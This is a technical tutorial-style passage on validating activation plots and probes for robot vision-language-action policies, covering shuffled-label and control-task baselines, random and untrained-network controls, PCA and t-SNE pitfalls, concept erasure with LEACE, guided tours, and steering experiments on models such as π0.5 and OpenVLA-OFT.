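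Testing on held-out rollouts of familiar tasks can't rule out that an axis merely separates one task from another, like the one that scored 0.90 in the earlier example of tasks A and B. The next check is therefore to test on held-out tasks. Failure detectors usually do worse on these, which may be because the axis only separated the familiar tasks or because failure really looks different in the new ones. Computing the ROC-AUC separately within each familiar task helps to tell these explanations apart, because an axis that only separates tasks scores about 0.5 within each.

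The score is also worth computing within each held-out task. If one held-out task is much harder than another, an axis that ranks all the rollouts of the hard task higher gets a good pooled score even if it cannot distinguish failures from successes within either task.

### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher reassigns the outcomes at random, refits the axis and scores it on held-out data as before. The held-out ROC-AUC should average 0.5. The training plot made from shuffled labels shows how large a gap the fitting procedure creates by itself.

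The researcher has to shuffle outcomes between whole rollouts, so that all steps in a rollout share one label. If steps from the same rollout are mistakenly in both the training and test sets, a probe can then score well on shuffled outcomes by recognising the rollout, which exposes the mistake. Shuffling the labels of individual steps would hide the mistake by bringing the score down to 0.5. Repeating the shuffle gives a significance test, because an axis with no information about the outcome would beat all of 99 shuffled scores only once in a hundred times.

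Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) used this control on π0.5 in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*. In the part of π0.5 that generates actions, each sublayer adds a "shift vector" to its normalised input. The researchers took the change in each shift vector from before to after reinforcement learning as an axis. They projected the activations onto all these axes, averaged each coordinate over the rollout and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict success, using 70% of the tasks for training and the other 30% for testing. The table gives the held-out ROC-AUC in per cent, with the average over shuffled runs beside each real result.

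| Benchmark | Before RL, real labels | Before RL, shuffled | After RL, real labels | After RL, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.6 | 46.5 | 96.6 | 51.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.6 | 53.4 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.9 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 52.6 |
| ManiSkill | 99.6 | 51.8 | 98.3 | 46.5 |
| MetaWorld | 74.2 | 49.4 | 90.1 | 49.4 |

The shuffled scores stay close to 50%, and most of the real scores are far above them. The evidence is much weaker for LIBERO-Goal after reinforcement learning than elsewhere, since the real score there was 68.0% and the matching shuffled scores were 52.6% ± 6.4 points.

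Oh and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of predicted successes that are correct with the share of actual successes the probe finds. Probes trained on shuffled labels still reached an average F1 of 87.1% on ManiSkill and 86.2% on LIBERO-Object after reinforcement learning. A probe can score this high without any information about the outcome because the trained policy rarely fails. The policy succeeded in 94.7% of rollouts on the LIBERO-Object test tasks, so predicting success every time would give an F1 of about 97.3%. The real probe scored the same, which would look excellent without the shuffled-label results for comparison.

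Shuffling breaks every link between activations and outcomes, including uninteresting ones, so a probe that only detects how long each rollout lasted can also easily beat the shuffled control.

### Control tasks

Control tasks measure how well a probe could do by recognising something other than the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes on the language model ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get the tags right only by memorising which word had which tag.

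They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small nonlinear network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

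A control for robot policies could label all rollouts of a task with the same outcome, chosen at random for each task. A probe that predicts these outcomes on new rollouts of the same tasks must be using information about task identity. The control works only for tasks in the probe's training data, because no probe can predict the random outcome of a new task better than chance.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that would suit rollouts well. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. The other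 shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe that relied only on position would not beat it. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average ROC-AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for a robot policy is to shuffle outcomes only among rollouts of the same task and compare their activations at the same policy step.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't help predict random labels, so that control accuracy is due to the probe alone. Its own probe, which queries a language model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on the control version of part-of-speech tagging. That made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The objection also applies to robots. A policy needs to represent which task it is doing, so a high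 score on random task labels may simply reflect that representation, not the power of the probe. Either way, a high score means that the failure axis could be using task identity.

### Random directions

Another control is to compute the held-out ROC-AUC along each of several random directions instead of the probe axis. This rules out the possibility that almost any axis would have shown the gap.

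In 6,144 dimensions with equal variance, a probe axis very easily separates the classes better than a random direction does. A real difference of 6.4 standard deviations along the probe axis typically shrinks to about 0.08 along a random one. Random mixtures of the centred activations make a fairer comparison, because they favour the directions in which the data vary. If these mixtures separate the classes almost as well as the probe does, the class difference is one of the main sources of variation in the recordings. It may then come from a broad factor such as lighting or camera position, and calling the probe axis "the failure direction" would be misleading. Random directions also serve as a control in steering experiments, where they show whether any push of the same size would have changed the robot's behaviour.

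### Untrained networks

A real, repeatable separation may come from the inputs rather than from anything the policy learned. Images of a dropped object differ from images of a held one, and a network with random weights preserves much of that difference in its activations. The control is to run the same inputs through an untrained copy of the network, refit the axes and compare the two networks' held-out scores.

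A probe can be almost as accurate on a partly random network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's second layer and from a network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but had random weights above them. Accuracy was 96.6% for the trained layer and 96.3% for the random network. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random network, which suggests that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training the layer contributed almost nothing.

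Two baselines are useful for a VLA. A copy with random weights shows what the images and the architecture contribute, and the vision-language model before robot training shows what pretraining adds. Bhardwaj and colleagues made the second comparison between π0.5 and PaliGemma.

### Unsupervised plots need controls too

PCA is much less likely than a probe to separate random labels, but it can still show structure that has nothing to do with learning. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) studied policies that learn to lift an object from a tray with a simulated robot arm. Some policies received the camera image directly. Others received a short code for the image from a separate network, trained beforehand to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images.

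The researchers recorded 64 activations per step from each policy, plotted them on three principal components and coloured the dots by reward, which rises as the gripper approaches the object. In both trained policies, dots with similar rewards lay close together. The dots from an untrained policy that received the codes looked about as orderly as those from its trained counterpart, and they remained orderly under four different ways of setting the random weights. The dots from an untrained policy that received images showed no such order.

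The same control therefore leads to different conclusions for the two kinds of policy. For the policies that received codes, the plot is poor evidence that the policy learned to organise its activations, because the codes were already organised. McInroe and colleagues also draw this conclusion. For the policies that received images, the visible order appeared during training, but the untrained network may already have contained the same information in directions that the three components left out.

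The comparison also uses little data, with three successful episodes of at most 40 actions in each plot, and the researchers judged the order by eye. During a successful grasp the gripper moves steadily closer to the object, so reward, time and the camera image all change together. Any network that maps similar images to similar activations should therefore show some smooth ordering by reward.

PCA can produce a smooth curve from a random walk. If the activations in a rollout change by an independent random step at each timestep, in thousands of dimensions, the top component explains about 61% of the variance (6/π²) and the second about 15%. A plot of one against the other traces a parabola, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a task with a beginning, a turning point and an end. Comparing the rollout's plot with that of a simulated random walk of the same number of steps shows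 how much of the curve could come from random steps alone.

### Choosing by eye is a form of fitting

Choosing the clearest of many plots, whether they differ in layer, t-SNE seed or pair of components, fits the result to the labels and can greatly exaggerate the separation. If a researcher tests 20 independent axes that carry no information about success on 20 failed and 20 successful rollouts, each ROC-AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.09 around 0.5, and the highest of the 20 is about 0.67 on average. The bias is smaller when choosing among 20 layers, because neighbouring layers give similar results, but it is still present.

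Choosing the layer that best separates the labels can exaggerate the separation. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the label colours while they choose, or by reporting the result on rollouts they didn't use to choose. A shuffled-label control should repeat the whole search for each shuffle, because shuffling the labels only after choosing the best layer doesn't account for the advantage gained by choosing.

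Oh and colleagues show that a single axis chosen on training tasks can separate successes from failures poorly on new tasks. They tested both a combination of all their axes and the single axis with the best F1 on the training tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the single axis scored between 96.9% and 99.0% on the held-out tasks of three benchmarks, but only 51.2% on those of LIBERO-Goal, where the combination scored 98.9%. A plot of that axis alone would have shown successes and failures mixed together, even though a linear probe separates them almost perfectly in the same latent space.

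Which layer looks best also depends on the measure. In ELMo, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to recognise there. Similarly, the layer that separates robot failures most clearly could be the one where tasks are easiest to recognise.

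### What to print beside a plot

A caption can give readers most of what they need to judge a separation. It should state the explained variance and two held-out ROC-AUC values, one for a linear probe that uses the full latent space and one for a linear classifier that uses only the two plotted coordinates. Both classifiers should learn from the training rollouts alone. Comparing the two values shows whether the plot has hidden a real difference, as in these cases from earlier examples:

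| Plot | Explained variance | ROC-AUC, full space | ROC-AUC, plotted plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-dimensional example, top two components | 55% | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| 100-dimensional example, probe axis and top component | 46% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 600 random points, mean-difference axis and random axis | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The random points would look the most cleanly separated of the three if the plot showed the training data, so the caption also has to specify which data the dots come from. It should give the number of failed rollouts, successful rollouts and tasks, as well as the number of dots. For a t-SNE map, it also needs the perplexity, the seed and the number of maps the researcher tried.

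The last item is how the researcher chose the axes, including the options tried but not shown. For a probe plane, the caption might read: "Horizontal axis: logistic regression for failure at layer 16, the best of eight layers on validation rollouts. Vertical axis: largest remaining principal component. Each dot is one of 200 held-out rollouts (60 failed, 140 successful) from 12 unseen tasks."

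## Finding structure that the labels do not name

A probe plane can pass all of these checks and still hide most of what distinguishes one rollout from another. It shows one labelled difference along the probe axis and one other direction along the second axis. Any other variation, such as how the robot failed, is visible only if it happens to lie partly in that plane.

### What a probe plane leaves out

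As in any linear plot, activations that share a point can be far apart in latent space, and they may come from different kinds of failure. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, describes robots that repeat the same unsuccessful grasp and robots that keep making large movements without progress. Both count as failures, so a failure probe is not trained to distinguish them.

Discriminant analysis can even push subgroups together, because it gives little weight to directions in which a class varies widely, and a class made of two distant groups varies most in the direction that separates them. Suppose each activation has two numbers and half of the rollouts are successes, centred on (0, 0). Three quarters of the failures are dropped objects, centred on (2, 4), and the rest are wrong targets, centred on (2, −4). Within each of these three groups, the two numbers vary independently with variance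 1. The split between the two kinds of failure adds 0.75 × 0.25 × 8² = 12 to the variance of the failures' second number, so the within-class covariance matrix V, averaged over both classes, has 1 and 7 on its diagonal. The average failure lies at (2, 2), so the discriminant axis V⁻¹(2, 2) is proportional to (7, 1). Dropped objects and wrong targets are 8 units apart in latent space but only 1.1 units apart along this axis, where they look like a single cloud.

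Continuous variation and curved paths can disappear in the same way. As a robot repeats a grasp, its latent state might trace a loop, passing through (cos φ, sin φ) at phase φ of the movement. A plot of only the first coordinate flattens the loop into a line, where the approach and the retreat overlap.

### Two kinds of bag

The clearest example of hidden subgroups comes from an image classifier rather than a policy. In 2021, Hoyt and Owen, whose class-specific axes were discussed earlier, made t-SNE maps of held-out images at sixteen depths in a ResNet that sorts pictures of clothing into ten categories. Up to layer 49, the images labelled "bag" form two widely separated clusters. One contains purses with a handle well above the bag. The other contains clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose strap lies close to the bag. The clusters touch by about layer 91 and have merged by layer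 163 or 173.

The two kinds probably merged because training never rewarded the network for telling them apart, though Hoyt and Owen leave open why this happens so late. The network had not lost the distinction entirely. At the last layer examined, the images still formed two nearly touching peaks along the bags' own class axis, and the images at the two ends were clearly of different kinds. Sandals also formed two peaks at intermediate layers, although the t-SNE maps never showed them as two clear groups.

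Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measured how well a network can preserve distinctions that its labels omit. They merged the ten categories of a photo collection into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet on the five labels. Its last-layer activations formed five tight clusters, but when the researchers ran t-SNE on one pair at a time, each map showed two groups that matched the original categories. They then split every pair in two with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and trained a linear probe on the ten resulting groups. On test images, the probe identified the original categories with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

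The researchers knew to look for exactly two groups in each pair, which made the task easier. ResNet and DenseNet kept the hidden categories apart, but VGG, another image network, did not. When the researchers trained on natural groupings instead of arbitrary ones, similar categories stayed mixed, such as bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters.

A policy trained to imitate movements receives no outcome labels, so its training does not push different failures together the way the clothing classifier's training may have pushed the bags together. A detector trained only to tell failure from success is more like the clothing classifier, so its last layer is probably a poor place to look for kinds of failure.

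### Behavioural modes in Mountain Car

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, looked for unlabelled groups in the activations of a policy for Mountain Car. In this standard exercise, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. From some starting points it can drive straight up, but from others it first has to climb the left-hand hill to gain energy. The researchers ran the policy from 100 starting points and recorded the 64 activations of its second-to-last layer at every step.

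The researchers reduced the 64 numbers to 13 with PaCMAP, a nonlinear method related to t-SNE and UMAP. They chose 13 because 13 principal components explained 99.9% of the variance. To preserve the coarse layout, PaCMAP pulls together both near neighbours and "mid-near" pairs. It finds a mid-near partner for each activation by sampling six others and taking the second closest.

The clustering algorithm TRACLUS then cut each run wherever its path through the reduced space changed sharply, and grouped the segments by the distances and angles between them. One run can therefore pass through several groups, each meant to correspond to a mode of behaviour. Clustering the original 64 numbers gave 17 groups, some of which mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. Clustering after PaCMAP gave 42 finer groups, including one in which the car accelerates right to climb directly to the goal and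 another in which it switches its direction of acceleration.

Some runs that started in the same group continued very differently, and the researchers suspected mistakes. In one run, the car began in the climbing group but then turned back to gain energy on the left. Forcing it to accelerate left on the first step raised the total reward from 17 to 22. In another, the car began by switching direction and then drove straight up. Forcing it to accelerate right for the first three steps raised the reward from 37 to 41. Each step subtracts one point and reaching the goal adds 100, so the car arrived five steps sooner in the first run and four steps sooner in the second.

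Remman and Lekkas overrode the actions by hand rather than retraining the network, and they report improvements from only two starting points. They acknowledge that someone who knows the task could have found the mistakes by watching the car. The policy's only inputs are the car's position and velocity, so the clusters divide a two-dimensional space that is easy to plot without clustering. Clustering could add more for a robot that works from camera images, which can't be plotted this way, but this experiment doesn't test that.

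### Removing the class before plotting again

A large class difference can take up the leading axes of a PCA plot or dominate the neighbourhoods in a t-SNE map. Removing it first makes other structure easier to find.

Training a logistic regression and deleting its direction a, by replacing x with x − (a·x)a, can leave the class decodable, because the most accurate axis may differ in direction from the difference between the class averages. In the earlier example of two correlated numbers, a new probe still classifies 69% of the points correctly after the deletion.

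Researchers can repeat the deletion with a new probe each time, a method called iterative nullspace projection. *LEACE* (2023) tests it on BERT, a language model, with 18 part-of-speech tags as the classes. After 20 rounds the method had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

The alternative proposed there, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions. It relies on the fact that a linear predictor can't improve on a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average. The proof applies to convex losses, for which a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If the averages are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so it can't beat the best constant guess. If they differ, giving a small weight to the direction of the difference improves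 on that guess under the loss that logistic regression uses.

For two classes whose averages differ by δ = μ_F − μ_S, the LEACE formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · (w·(x − m)) / (w·δ),

where m is the overall average and w = V⁻¹δ is the discriminant axis. The discriminant score determines how much to subtract, and δ determines the direction. In the example with two correlated numbers, w is proportional to (1, −0.9) and δ is (2, 0). Once the data are centred, LEACE replaces the first number with 0.9 times the second and leaves the second unchanged. Both classes then have the same average. Deleting the direction δ outright would also achieve this, but it would change the points more, by a mean squared distance of 2 instead of 1.19.

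LEACE can leave other information largely intact. Using it to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

If every plotted rollout has a known outcome, a simpler option is to subtract from each activation the average of its class. In the example of dropped objects and wrong targets, the two kinds of failure remain 8 units apart, and PCA's first component is the second number. Wrong targets form a separate cluster, while dropped objects overlap with the successes. That overlap is meaningless, because the subtraction gave successes and failures the same average.

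The averages must come from the plotted rollouts. Averages from other rollouts differ partly by chance, as in the earlier example of 600 random points, and subtracting each label's average from the new points with that label would create a gap as large as that chance difference.

Making the class averages equal doesn't remove all traces of the class. In the earlier grip-strength example, the averages are equal from the start, so neither method changes anything, and t-SNE might still show the failures as separate groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it. A logistic regression fitted to the same data scores a ROC-AUC of 0.5 by construction, so the check needs held-out rollouts.

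### When outcome and task overlap

Removing the outcome across all tasks can leave it decodable within each one. Consider again a policy that fails at 90 of 100 attempts at task A and 10 of 100 at task B. Suppose failures and successes had the same average within each task, μ_A for one and μ_B for the other. The overall averages of failures and successes would then differ by

(0.9μ_A + 0.1μ_B) − (0.1μ_A + 0.9μ_B) = 0.8(μ_A − μ_B).

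This is zero only if the two tasks also have the same average. So equalising the overall averages either removes the linear difference between the tasks or leaves a difference between failures and successes within at least one task.

He and colleagues prove this for any two associated binary labels. They also applied LEACE to the activations of four image networks, using 85 pairs of attributes from face photographs. In all four networks, the erased attribute remained detectable among images that shared the other attribute. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each task instead. For a plot of labelled rollouts, subtracting from each rollout the average for its combination of task and outcome removes both differences, provided each combination has several rollouts.

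t-SNE can also discount a known label while it builds the map, as Kang, García García and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Conditional t-SNE*. Heiter, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Revised Conditional t-SNE*, found that this can merge the wrong groups. They generated 1,500 points in two large clusters, each containing the same three smaller ones. Given the labels of the large clusters, the map should have shown three groups, but it overlaid groups that did not match. The program considered only each point's nearest neighbours, which all came from the same large cluster, so it had no information about which groups corresponded.

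The revised method, which takes half of each point's neighbours from points with a different label, recovered the three groups. It was less successful on 14,890 pancreas cells measured with five technologies. Discounting the technology reduced the agreement between each cell's neighbours on the map and its neighbours in the original data from 0.44 to 0.24, on a scale where a random map scores 0.

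### From a leftover group to a new probe

A researcher can combine both kinds of view as follows:

1. Draw the probe plane for success and failure on held-out rollouts.
2. Take one activation per rollout and subtract the average for its combination of task and outcome.
3. Run PCA or t-SNE on the remainder, for all rollouts together and for the failures alone.
4. Colour the same map by task, by time and by outcome.
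5. Watch the rollouts in any group that these colours do not explain.
6. Describe what they have in common, label rollouts accordingly and train a new probe.

Groups that match the outcome colours are also worth examining, because they may come from a nonlinear class difference or from a distinct subgroup, like the wrong targets in the example.

Grouping without labels can recover recognisable types of failure. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorted the collisions of a simulated indoor robot into groups that included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. Several matched causes researchers had identified by hand. However, the method grouped camera footage, so its categories describe the scenes and may not match anything the policy distinguishes.

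The new probe can predict cluster membership accurately even if the clusters mean nothing. For example, if k-means cuts a single round cloud in half, a linear probe can predict the halves almost perfectly, because a flat boundary separates them. A better test is to have someone who hasn't seen the map label new rollouts using the cluster's description, such as "the gripper closed before it reached the object", and to score the probe on those labels. The 93% accuracy that Yang and colleagues report is convincing because they scored their probe against the original categories, which the clustering had not used.

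The new probe also provides a second axis. In the example, a probe trained to tell dropped objects from wrong targets would use the second number. With that number on the vertical axis and the failure score on the horizontal, the two kinds of failure no longer overlap.

### Rotating between planes

When comparing plots of several planes, viewers can struggle to match the dots in one plot to those in another. A tour animates the change from one plane to the next so that viewers can follow each dot. A grand tour moves between random planes, while a guided tour moves between planes that the researcher picks directly or finds by maximising a score such as the separation between clusters.

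The simplest guided tour keeps the failure axis a horizontal and turns the vertical axis from b to another direction u:

v(θ) = cos θ · b + sin θ · u,

with θ running from 0 to 90 degrees. If a, b and u are perpendicular and have length one, every frame is an ordinary linear projection and cannot exaggerate distances. For planes with no axis in common, the usual path is the shortest one that does not also spin the picture within its own plane, as *Frame to frame interpolation for high-dimensional data visualisation using the woylier package* (2023) explains.

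The frames in between can show structure that the two end views leave ambiguous. Suppose the failures form two clumps along b, at heights −1 and 1, and two along u at the same heights. Both still plots look the same whether there are two groups of failures or four. Halfway through the rotation, four equal groups would appear at heights −1.4, 0 and 1.4, with twice as many dots at 0 as at either of the other heights. Two groups would appear either at −1.4 and 1.4 or together at 0. Highlighting one clump in both still plots would also distinguish two groups from four, but only if the viewer thought to select it.

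Hoyt and Owen made guided tours through pairs of their class-specific axes. At layer 141 of the clothing network, the bags extend in two opposite directions, even though their two clusters on the t-SNE map had joined by about layer 91. In the photograph network, the dots for trucks bend into those for cars. Random planes through the same axes showed the categories as streaks extending from a common core, but showed little about how the streaks were related.

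Random planes would be even less informative in the full latent space of a policy, because a difference along one of 6,144 directions almost vanishes in a typical plane. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) recommends reducing the data with principal components before a tour. Guided tours search for high-scoring planes, and with so many dimensions they can find clumps even in pure noise, so any clumps need to reappear on held-out rollouts.

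Tours can also reveal continuous variation that is hidden in a projection showing separate clusters. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020), Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used a grand tour and then adjusted the axes by hand to examine which categories a clothing classifier confuses. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lie mostly along the edges of a triangle, so the classifier usually confuses only two of the three at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts also fill the inside of their triangle, so it often confuses all three. UMAP separated the three kinds of footwear but did not show whether the classifier confused them in pairs or all together.

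*dtour* (2026), which introduces software for such animations, uses a tour to check a UMAP plot of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains. UMAP split one cell type into two distant clusters, but those cells stayed together throughout a tour of the first eight principal components. The paper concludes that UMAP created the split. This is likely but not certain, because the tour moved only between pairs of successive components and could have missed a split along some other combination.

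## Testing whether the policy uses a plotted direction

An axis can separate failures from successes on held-out tasks even if the policy does not use it to choose actions. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the axis while the policy runs and check whether the robot behaves differently.

### Why variance and accuracy are not enough

A layer's activation x affects the robot only through the layers that follow. Let B be a measure of behaviour, such as the height of a mug after the robot's next movement. A small push of size ε along a direction a of length one changes B by about

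ε(g·a),

where g is the gradient, the list of how much B changes per unit of each number in x. Neither PCA nor probe training involves the later layers, which determine g. The product g·a can therefore be zero or negative on an axis with large variance or excellent accuracy.

Suppose an activation has three numbers: the mug's current height h, the height r it should reach, and the brightness of the scene. The later layers ignore the brightness and command a lift of (r − h)/2. A probe for the current height would use the first number and be perfectly accurate. But adding 1 to that number makes the network command half a unit less lift, so the mug ends up lower. The direction that raises the mug fastest subtracts from the first number and adds the same amount to the second.

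Brightness could have the largest variance of the three. If the robot fails more often in dim scenes, perhaps because its estimate of h is worse there, brightness would also help a probe predict failure. But changing the brightness number would not affect the policy's actions.

Real policies also carry information they barely use, such as the previous camera frame, which Liao and Cao recovered from Octo-Small's final layer. Grant and colleagues found that a linear probe on π0.5's late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told the robot not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary instruction.

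### Sliding the dots and flattening them

Both standard interventions replace x with

x′ = x + (t − a·x)a,

which sets the coordinate along a to a chosen value t and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Steering uses t = a·x + α, so x′ = x + αa and every dot in the plot slides sideways by α. Projecting out gives every activation the same t, usually zero or the average coordinate, so all the dots collapse onto a vertical line. Steering tests whether a shift along the axis is enough to change behaviour, and projecting out tests whether the policy needs the variation along it.

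The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the axis on training rollouts, and choose the layer, the strength α and the behaviour to measure before looking at the test rollouts.
2. Start the policy from a held-out state and let it compute as far as the chosen layer.
3. Replace x with x′, let the remaining layers compute the action, and carry it out. Repeat this at every policy step.
4. Run the policy again from the same state with no change, with other values of α (including negative ones) and with the control directions.

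A dot usually represents an average over many tokens, and many different changes to the tokens would move it by the same amount. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove that adding the same vector u to every token is the smallest such change. If the changes δⱼ to N tokens average to u, then

Σ|δⱼ|² = N|u|² + Σ|δⱼ − u|²,

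which is smallest when every δⱼ equals u. For a vector that joins several averages, like the one Podolinsky and colleagues plotted, each token would receive only the part of the axis that belongs to its own camera or to the instruction.

### Telling an effect from damage

Any large enough change to a policy's activations can make the robot fail, so failure after a change along a plotted direction is weak evidence that the policy uses that direction. Grant and colleagues replaced the activations at two layers of π0.5's action-generating network with random vectors of the same length, and success fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another.

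However, random vectors did not produce any particular behaviour. When the researchers copied in activations recorded during a different task, the robot's actions resembled that task's in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with 45.5% of 200 episodes for random vectors, which is about chance. On a physical arm, copied activations made the robot perform the other task in 44 of 52 rollouts, and random vectors did so in 1 of 48. These experiments replaced whole activations, but the same reasoning applies to moving activations along one axis. A convincing effect is specific, reverses when α changes sign, and is larger than the effect of random directions.

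The random pushes have to be as large as the real one. This is easy to get wrong when projecting out a direction, because projecting a random direction out of a vector of 1,024 numbers removes on average only about a thousandth of its squared length. A fairer control shifts each activation in a random direction by the same distance that the original projection moved it.

### Five directions in OpenVLA-OFT

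Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared probe directions with the best direction they could measure. They used OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates. The model's last layer produces 56 vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each of seven commands at each of eight time steps. A small network called the action head turns these vectors into an eight-step movement. The researchers changed the activation just before the action head, without altering the simulated scene, and measured where the gripper and mugs ended up.

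One of their probes predicts a quantity's current value. On held-out episodes it explained 94% to 97% of the variance in the heights of the gripper and the two mugs. A researcher would normally use its weight vector, called the static direction, as a plot axis.

Another probe predicts how much a given movement will change the quantity:

change ≈ z·(Ls).

Here z contains the activation's leading 32 principal components, s is a list of totals that summarises the movement, and L is a fitted matrix. To collect data for the fit, the researchers carried out 32 alternative movements from each of 404 saved states. On held-out episodes, this probe explained 90% to 98% of the variance in how the mugs moved.

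If s stays fixed, the predicted change rises fastest along Ls, the raw probe direction. But the head computes the movement from z, so a push on z also changes s. Let D be the table of how much each entry of s changes per unit of each entry of z. Following the push through the head gives a different direction,

Dᵀ(Lᵀz),

which is the probe direction transported through the action head. Computing D only requires nudging the activation and rerunning the head, without a simulator.

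To measure the gradient directly as a benchmark, the researchers pushed each of the 32 components in turn and ran the resulting movements in the simulator. They also tried three random directions. All pushes had the same length, at most 4% of the activation's own length. The researchers fitted the components and probes on half of the episodes, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives the median change in millimetres, over 20 held-out states, between the strongest negative and positive pushes.

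| Intended effect | Simulator gradient | Transported | Raw | Static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the gripper | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| Raise the white mug | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Raise the yellow-and-white mug | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug closer to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow-and-white mug closer to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
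| Gripper closer to the white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gripper closer to the yellow-and-white mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

The transported direction closely matched the simulator gradient, with a median cosine of at least 0.98 for every quantity. Its effect rose steadily with push strength in 138 of the 140 tests. The raw direction produced 4% to 74% of the gradient's effect.

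Pushing along the static direction lowered all three heights, although the static probe predicted them very accurately. It also moved the white mug away from its plate in all 20 states. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may be compensating for what it perceives, as in the example where a higher h leads to less lift, but they have not tested this. All the pushes were limited to 32 principal components, whereas the static probe used 256, so the push may also have left out part of that probe's direction.

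Of the three probe directions, only the static one is the same in every state and can serve as a fixed axis. The raw direction changes with the planned movement, and the transported direction changes with the current activation.

The close match with the simulator is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers pushed the activation immediately before the head and used the head's response to choose the direction. The action was therefore bound to change, and the experiment tested only whether the probe correctly predicts the physical result. The researchers also chose states where the alternative movements made the most difference, and they studied a single task.

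The effect carried over to a longer run. The researchers steered the robot for 2.4 seconds from one held-out starting state, recomputing the transported direction before each of six movements. The gripper ended 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm from it when they steered towards the mug and 20 cm from it when they steered away. When they steered towards the other mug instead, the robot came 2.8 cm closer to that mug but still headed for the white one first.

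### Fixed directions that do steer

Buurmeijer and colleagues successfully steered a robot's behaviour using fixed probe directions. They trained a linear probe to predict a feature of the behaviour from the average activation at one layer. Their controller acts only when the prediction falls outside a target range, making the smallest change to the activation that brings the prediction to the nearest edge of the range. The formula for x′ gives this change when t is set to that edge. Adding the same vector to every activation would instead shift the whole cloud of dots and leave some of them outside the range.

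The controller guarantees only that the probe's prediction ends up in range, so the researchers also measured behaviour. On 50 LIBERO episodes, they pushed the activations of π0, an older model from the makers of π0.5, and the related π0-FAST along probe directions for the movement commands. Stronger pushes generally produced larger changes in the average command. They then ran π0.5 with the controller, using 100 rollouts per method for the simulated wine bottle task and 50 for each task on a physical robot. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted. "Value vectors" is an earlier steering method that overwrites selected activations.

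| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Prompting | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The results probably differ because these probes predict what the robot will do, whereas the static probes of Jeong and colleagues predict where things are. In the mug example, raising the number for the desired height r lifts the mug, while raising the number for its current height lowers it. Buurmeijer and colleagues also intervened at different layers, in the vision-language part of π0.5, well before the actions.

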